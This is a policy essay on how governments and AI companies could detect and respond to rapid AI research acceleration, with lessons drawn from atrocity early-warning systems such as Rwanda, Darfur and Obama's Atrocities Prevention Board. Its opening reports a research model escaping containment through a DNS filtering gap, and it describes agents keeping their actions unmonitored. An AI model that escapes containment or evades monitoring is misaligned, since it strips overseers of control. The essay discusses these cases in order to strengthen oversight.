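An incident on 20 September tested those procedures. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took two and a half hours for someone to halt the run by hand.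 OpenAI had good evidence, a written procedure and full authority over its own computers, but still had a small warning-response gap.

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to its *Control Room*. The output also stops if the system itself goes down.

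Those 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so the system cannot help if staff hesitate or if no alert arrives. BNN Bloomberg also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

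The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for 11 days and start again. It is weaker evidence that one would stop because research was going too fast. An escape is obvious and has a technical remedy, but a doubling in the pace of research sets off no alarm and may look like success.

### The case against early rules

If laws take this long, governments have to start writing them before they know exactly what they are regulating. The social scientist David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control while it is new, when nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is expensive to change. A legislature that acts early may therefore choose the wrong rule, and companies and officials who have adapted to it will then have reasons to keep it.

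OpenAI's own policies are a mild example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting a safety document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were still theoretical. The example is mild because a company can replace such a document whenever it likes, while a bad law could stay in force for decades.

This objection is strong against fixed thresholds. The 100-hour threshold would come into force five months after models had passed it. A legislature that expected this might choose 270 hours instead. But if the doubling time then went back to 6.5 months, no model would reach 270 hours for nearly two years, and the law would apply to nobody for its first ten months.

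The objection is much weaker against powers that are useful however fast AI advances, such as a right to inspect models or to order a short halt. Legislators can give these powers an expiry date and let a regulator adjust the numbers. Officials could misuse their discretion, so developers should be able to appeal, but a short halt should stay in force while a court considers the appeal.

### Acting in steps and preparing early

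Diplomats usually increase pressure gradually, from private requests to public statements, resolutions and sanctions. This gives an opponent the chance to back down, as the RSF seems to have done for a while in June 2024. Gradual escalation would work poorly for AI acceleration if every step needed a new law, because three steps of a year each would allow ten doublings, or growth of about a thousandfold.

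Escalation can still work if governments and companies agree on the steps beforehand. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The distance between the lines should depend on how long the response takes. For a measure that doubles every 3.6 months, a yellow line set at one-tenth of the red line gives about a year's notice. That is too little time for a law like New York's but plenty for an inspection.

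Waiting for confirmation is a poor model for AI warnings. The Foreign Office wanted the Yale lab to be sure before it warned that El Fasher was falling. Under OpenAI's August procedure, by contrast, staff must stop unless they can show that the alert is false. That rule would be reckless for sending troops into a war, but an unnecessary pause in a training run wastes some time and computing power, and the company can resume afterwards. Longer checks can also take place during a pause instead of before it. An assessment as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would fit within the 90-day maximum wait that Amodei has proposed, although rivals that did not have to wait would continue their development.

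Preparation is the most valuable of the three, because governments can do the slow work before they need the result. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. Governments could likewise draft emergency powers over AI training now and recruit the inspectors who would use them. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, so that authorities can plan ahead.

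Governments and companies should also rehearse. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during a real escape, and a drill might have exposed the fault while the model was still offline.

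## Owners, triggers and warnings fitted to the recipient

Someone in government has to draft emergency powers, recruit inspectors and run drills before a warning about AI arrives. Specialists in atrocity prevention learned that such work gets done only when it is somebody's job, and they have spent decades trying to change how governments handle warnings. Their reforms concern offices, reporting channels and deadlines, which work in much the same way whatever the danger. The reforms should carry over to AI more easily than lessons about militias or victims, though their record is mixed even against atrocities.

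### The Atrocities Prevention Board

A warning that concerns several departments can fail because each assumes that another is handling it. In her 2002 book *"A Problem from Hell"*, Samantha Power, who later advised President Obama, argued that American officials had reassured themselves during past genocides that somebody must be handling the crisis, because the bureaucracy was always discussing it. In August 2011 Obama ordered the creation of an Atrocities Prevention Board, a standing committee with members from every national security department, to watch for crises that had not yet reached the cabinet.

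The fullest account of the board's work is *Atrocity Prevention Under the Obama Administration* (2018) by Stephen Pomper, a former chairman who also drew on interviews with more than 30 former officials and other insiders. The board met every month, and a more junior group met about once a week. The White House chose members at the assistant secretary level because it could not expect cabinet members or their deputies to attend. David Pressman, who had worked on atrocity prevention at the White House, thought this deprived the board of its most useful function, which was to push senior people into hard choices and make it politically damaging to avoid them.

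The board generally stayed out of any crisis that a group of equal or higher rank was already handling, which ruled out Syria, Libya and Sudan. When it discussed Syria anyway in 2012, the meeting took up an enormous amount of staff time and produced almost nothing.

The board did better with Myanmar, where violence that summer had killed hundreds of Rohingya. In October the American ambassador joined a meeting by video, and senior officials agreed that protecting the Rohingya had to be a priority in relations with the country. Obama was due to visit in November, which gave both governments a reason to act. Power negotiated eleven commitments from Myanmar's government, including one to deal with the violence, and Obama raised it in a speech there. But the government did little to keep its promises, and the army began its campaign against the Rohingya five years later. The board had won attention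 for a neglected group, and perhaps some time, but it could not make Myanmar's rulers change course.

For a board of this kind, AI acceleration would be more like Syria than Myanmar, because presidents and prime ministers already follow it and powerful ministries want the growth and military strength it may bring. The board's dispute with the US Treasury suggests how a junior AI committee would fare. Most departments wanted an order that would let the government impose sanctions on perpetrators of atrocities in any country. The Treasury objected, partly because its staff were already stretched. A cabinet-level meeting did not settle the dispute, and Obama never issued the order. A committee that can only bring departments together will usually lose to a finance ministry that objects, so an owner for AI warnings needs either a very senior chairman or legal powers of its own.

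Governments can also neglect or abolish an owner. Just Security, a law and policy journal, judged that in its early years the first Trump administration largely let the government's work on preventing atrocities wither. In 2019 the administration replaced the board with a task force. The new Elie Wiesel Act required the White House to report annually to Congress, but FCNL (2020), a Quaker lobbying group, complained of the second report's "shocking brevity" and warned that the law could not work unless senior leaders cared about it.

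*What the White House and Congress Can Do* (D'Alessandra, 2025) reports that the second Trump administration's plan for the State Department abolished the bureau that housed the task force's secretariat, and that the administration disbanded the working group that gathered intelligence on atrocities. Two former officials wrote in The Hill (*Trump is undermining his own law that prevents mass atrocities*) that the administration had missed the deadline for its 2025 report and had dismissed, reassigned or suspended nearly all the government's atrocity experts. By April 2026, the University of Notre Dame (2026) was describing most of the American system as dismantled.

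No AI body yet has everything an owner needs. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but can't demand a company's models. The US Commerce Department can force a company to withdraw a model, but companies don't know what would lead it to do so. Burnham's new Cabinet committee is senior enough. It could become the owner of AI warnings in Britain if it had to answer each of the institute's warnings in writing within, say, 14 days, and name the minister responsible. The minister could still decide to do nothing, but MPs would at least know that a minister had decided. They still don't know whether a minister decided on the options for protecting civilians in Sudan.

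The American experience is also a reason to give outsiders part of the job. After losing their posts, members of the task force wrote the missing report themselves and presented it to congressional staff. This was possible partly because much of the evidence about atrocities is public. Evaluators who lose access to an AI company have no comparable public evidence to use, so the law should let them take a warning straight to the legislature if ministers miss their deadline.

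### Dallaire's cable and the UN's reforms

Roméo Dallaire's cable from Rwanda is the standard example of a warning that never got to the right people, although it reached a senior office within hours. Dallaire (1994) sent it to General Maurice Baril, the military adviser at UN headquarters, under the subject line *Request for Protection of Informant*. The informant trained the ruling party's militia. The subject line did not indicate that the cable described a possible plan for extermination.

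The cable arrived on the evening of 10 January, New York time. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Genocide Fax* says that officials immediately told Dallaire to take no action until he had "clear guidance". The reply carried the signature of Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, but his assistant, Iqbal Riza, had drafted it.

They had reasons for caution. The United States and other permanent members of the Security Council were pressing the peacekeeping department every day to avoid another disaster like the one in Somalia, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and nobody had evaluated the informant's claims. Documents that the National Security Archive published 20 years later show that the informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, was a more complicated figure than Dallaire's memoirs suggest and operated on both sides of Rwanda's political and ethnic divisions.

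Doubt was a reason to check the story, but according to the reference entry *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, headquarters never ordered an investigation. Headquarters instead told the mission to take the allegations to President Habyarimana, whose own party ran the militia. On 12 January, Dallaire reported that the president was "very scared" by the reports of arms caches, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables. Riza and Annan later said they received so much information that they did not realise how significant the cable was.

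A direct line to the secretary-general might have helped, but the order to wait probably did more harm than the lack of such a line. Under that order, nothing would happen unless someone in New York decided otherwise. The order also stopped Dallaire from raiding the weapons cache, and a raid would have helped to show whether the informant was telling the truth.

The UN had opened an early warning office in 1988, with a staff of 40. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not want the UN collecting intelligence, and because other departments kept recalling the staff they had lent (McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy, 2023, *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat*). The secretary-general closed the office in 1992, two years before the genocide in Rwanda. Since the genocide, the UN has created teams to analyse risks, regular meetings at which departments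 compare what they know, a special adviser on preventing genocide and a shared framework for judging the danger of atrocities.

McLoughlin and colleagues credit these changes with a quicker response to violence in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010–11. In late 2020, however, UN offices identified a serious and growing risk in Ethiopia, and the Security Council barely mentioned it. McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that recent failures come from a lack of political will and no longer from a lack of warning. If so, better channels have solved the problem they could solve, which was that decision-makers didn't know about the risks.

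For AI acceleration, the biggest obstacle to a warning is likely to be inside the company, where an engineer's concern may have to get past several managers before any government hears of it. A regulator who received the engineer's report and began by asking the company to explain itself would repeat the mistake of informing Habyarimana. The regulator should first protect the engineer and secure the records. Inspectors should be able to examine those records without waiting for a minister's guidance, because the minister will need to know what they find.

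### What a usable trigger contains

With a trigger, officials agree in advance on what they would otherwise have to negotiate during a crisis. A trigger needs an indicator to watch, a threshold, a decision-maker, a deadline and an action. In August 2012 Obama called chemical weapons in Syria's civil war a "red line", but this trigger lacked most of these elements. The table compares that red line with an invented trigger for AI R&D automation.

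| Part | Obama's red line | Illustrative AI trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Movement or use of chemical weapons | Share of a company's R&D that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and the pace at which its models improve, both measured by outside evaluators |
| Threshold | "A whole bunch" of weapons | A share of 50%, or three times the company's 2025 pace |
| Decision-maker | Unclear whether Congress had to agree | The head of the national AI regulator, or a named deputy |
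| Deadline | None | The company reports within 3 days, and the regulator decides within another 14 |
| Action | None specified | A 30-day halt on using the newest model for AI research, while inspectors examine the company |

On 21 August 2013 the Syrian government killed civilians with sarin gas at Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States began preparing a limited strike. Ten days after the attack, Obama said he wanted Congress to approve the strike first, and it never took place. Russia then backed a UN plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Pomper believes the threat of force brought this about. A vague trigger can therefore have some effect if people believe force may follow. But the Syrian government went on killing civilians with weapons that the red line did not cover.

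The thresholds in the AI trigger are only examples. Neither Anthropic's 26% share nor its doubled pace would have set off the trigger. Reporting and deciding together take at most 17 days. At the current rate, time horizons grow by about 11% in that time, so the evidence would still be up to date.

If the regulator misses the deadline, the halt should begin automatically, so a regulator who thinks the alarm is false has to say so and give reasons. Under the order to Dallaire, nothing happened if headquarters did not reply.

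Companies would have ways to game the trigger. They could have an engineer click "approve" on each piece of AI work, so that it counted as closely supervised. That is why the trigger has two indicators, either of which can set it off. Suppose each one would miss a real acceleration 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The price is more false alarms. If each indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods when nothing is wrong, at least one will do so in 19% of them:

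1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

That rate is tolerable for a 30-day halt but would not be for a year-long one. The benefit would be smaller than calculated if the same company supplied the data for both indicators, because their errors wouldn't be fully independent.

A more serious problem is that people can redefine a threshold as they approach it. Companies now write their own safety policies, including the early warning threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed. A law could let the regulator tighten a threshold immediately but require published reasons and a six-month wait before loosening one. A company about to cross a threshold would then usually be too late to lobby for a looser one.

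Existing rules set some triggers and deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that the European Union's code for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines bind the companies, but an official can still receive a report on time and leave it unanswered.

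### Plans that fit together

Even a complete trigger covers only one organisation's response, and an AI emergency would involve several organisations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' policies contain clear internal triggers but do little to help companies, governments and infrastructure operators respond together. In a crisis, they would be discussing the response for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others were making decisions.

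Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to together contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know exactly where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers have the same difficulty, because nobody knows how much automation of AI research is too much. A legal trigger gives them a line they all know, where each can predict what the others will have to do, although it can't show where the real danger begins.

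The paper's remedy is a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might find that a developer was counting on its cloud provider to cut off computing power, while the provider planned to wait for a government order and the government expected the developer to act first.

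Other fields already have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, although many lack the capacity to meet their obligations. American regulators assign a lead agency to each critical industry, such as energy or water, so companies know whom to call.

Filing a plan is easy, and Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that companies may try to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Mengesha suggests making organisations post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Governments could start without bonds, since a first version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The scenarios should include one in which nothing visibly goes wrong but a company's research becomes three times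 as fast.

### Fitting the warning to the recipient

Owners and triggers determine where a warning goes and what should follow, but the recipient still has to believe it. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, the first chapter of their book *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt to persuade a particular person. They compared warnings across conflicts and over time, in cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, to find out why some made foreign policymakers pay attention, change their minds and prepare to act, while others didn't.

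In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) writes that earlier writers overestimated how many real warnings governments had received and underestimated how hard persuasion is. Experts rarely come across warnings, but ministers hear them constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the person warning them stands to gain. The people whose warnings worked best tended to know the decision-makers personally, to have been right before and to understand what those decision-makers cared about. They also tended to share their broad political outlook and to take professional risks. Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, took such a risk in 2004 when he warned about Darfur on BBC radio.

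Personal trust and a shared outlook help explain why the AI Security Institute's directors had an easier time with the British government than Yale's researchers did. Much of the current effort in Washington therefore seems badly aimed, because advisers who see AI executives as self-interested will not change their minds when those executives send more data. Meyer advises people who lack credibility with a decision-maker to go through someone who has it. Foreign policymakers often trust secret intelligence from human sources more than experts' analysis of public information, so an assessment by American intelligence agencies might achieve more than another open letter.

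One of the most successful warnings in the study described both the human suffering and how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the politicians' own electoral chances. Fitting a message to its audience is riskier when the warning is about AI. A national security adviser would probably be most interested in a rival country's progress, but emphasizing it could speed up the race. A safer warning would explain that the adviser's own government might lose control of systems its armed forces depend on.

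Recent experience affects how officials hear a warning. Governments acted early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 partly because they had just learned from the war in Kosovo. In early 2020, many people in Britain remembered accusations that the government had overreacted to swine flu in 2009, which may have made officials slower to take Covid-19 seriously. It also helps to give a warning before a scheduled decision or event, such as Obama's visit to Myanmar. For AI, that might mean the weeks before a company starts training its next model, when a delay costs less than stopping the run halfway.

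Meyer found that warnings were too often vague or hedged, and recommends stating the likelihood, timing and scale of the harm, along with options the recipient can act on today. Imperial College's model of Covid-19 was influential partly because it showed how death rates might differ under each policy. A warner who recommends something politically impossible may lose credibility, as Raymond risked doing when he proposed a peacekeeping force he didn't expect the Security Council to approve. But British officials at first considered a lockdown inconceivable, so warners should sometimes press for more than seems feasible.

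Someone warning about AI acceleration can't honestly give a precise probability, but can be precise about other things. A better letter to Burnham could have told him that AI was completing a quarter of the research at one leading company, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that nobody could say how likely an explosion was. It could have separated what he could do that week, such as asking every leading developer for the same figures, from what needed a new law, such as a right to inspect models. It could also have given the date of the next assessment and the results that would make the institute more or less worried.

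The study counts a warning as successful if people paid attention and began to act, even if they didn't prevent a war. Trusted insiders may also succeed partly because they ask for easier things. The study's advice is still useful because following it takes almost no effort or money.

### "Genocide" and "recursive self-improvement"

Officials who would rather not act can argue about what to call the danger. Power found that American officials confronted with genocide avoided the word because they thought it would strengthen the moral, legal and political case for acting. In 1994 the State Department would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred in Rwanda.

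The word "genocide" turned out to have less power than they feared. In September 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell declared that the killing in Darfur was genocide but said this finding required no new action. Governments can also act without the word. D'Alessandra's account shows that the United States had already imposed sanctions and export controls over China's repression of the Uyghurs before it formally called the repression genocide in 2021.

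Specialists responded by broadening their terms. The task force whose 2008 report inspired Obama's board defined its subject as all large-scale, deliberate attacks on civilians. The UN's framework for judging risk at first covered only genocide, and later all four crimes under the responsibility to protect. An official could then respond to a massacre without first proving that the killers meant to destroy a whole group. But Pomper thinks the broad definition, combined with the task force's claim that ending genocide was achievable, raised expectations that the board could never meet.

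"Recursive self-improvement" could give officials and companies a similar way to avoid responding. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development, which matters a great deal if legal duties depend on the distinction. Suppose a law forbade companies to let AI build its own successor with little or no human direction. A company could employ one person to approve each step and deny that the law applied. Critics could reply that any AI that writes code for its developer is already improving itself. Meanwhile, AI's share of the research could rise from 26% to 60% without anyone having to respond.

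Legal duties should therefore depend on measurements, as in the illustrative trigger, which does not mention recursive self-improvement. A graded scale would also help, because officials could take a small step without first agreeing that the worst had happened. China's emergency guide for generative AI, for example, has four levels of severity. For AI acceleration, the lowest level might require monthly reports, the next an inspection and the highest a halt.

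People can argue about grades as well. Japan did not give the Fukushima nuclear accident the highest rating on the international scale until a month after it began in March 2011. But the government had ordered people living nearby to evacuate on the first day, because that order depended on the state of the reactor, not the rating.

Campaigners may still find a dramatic label useful. The word "genocide" helped bring people out to protest over Darfur, and "intelligence explosion" is easier to remember than a percentage of research tasks. The label does harm only when a government makes it a condition of acting.

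### Have these reforms prevented anything?

There is little direct evidence that any of these reforms has prevented an atrocity. Pomper says it is impossible to know whether the US government would have acted without the board, and even harder to know whether American action changed what happened. Jake Sullivan, a former White House official, told him that another administration would have done "nothing" about the Central African Republic. Sullivan may be right, but he was judging a policy of the administration he had served in.

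McLoughlin and colleagues credit the UN's early warning in Côte d'Ivoire. The Obama administration listed the same crisis among its own successes, because it had worked with France to bring about a change of leader, and Russia had reluctantly supported pressure from the Security Council. All of these may have helped, but a single case can't show how much each contributed.

More cases would not settle the matter quickly. About 1.5 new mass killings begin worldwide each year, or 15 in a decade. Even a remarkably successful reform that prevented a quarter of them would leave about 11 in the next decade. But if mass killings start independently of one another, the number in a decade typically varies by about four (√15) by chance, so researchers could easily miss the improvement or see one that wasn't there.

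Governments can test whether a warning system for AI acceleration works, although counting disasters would be no use. A regulator could send a fictitious report through the system and time how long a named official took to make a decision. If the decision took three weeks against a two-week deadline, ministers would know what to fix. Such a test at the Foreign Office in 2023 would have helped Raymond's lab.

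A drill would not show whether officials were willing to act, because halting an imaginary training run has no real consequences. A harder test would be for the regulator to order a real halt of a day or two each year, at a time the company did not choose. OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that a leading developer could cope with a halt of that length.
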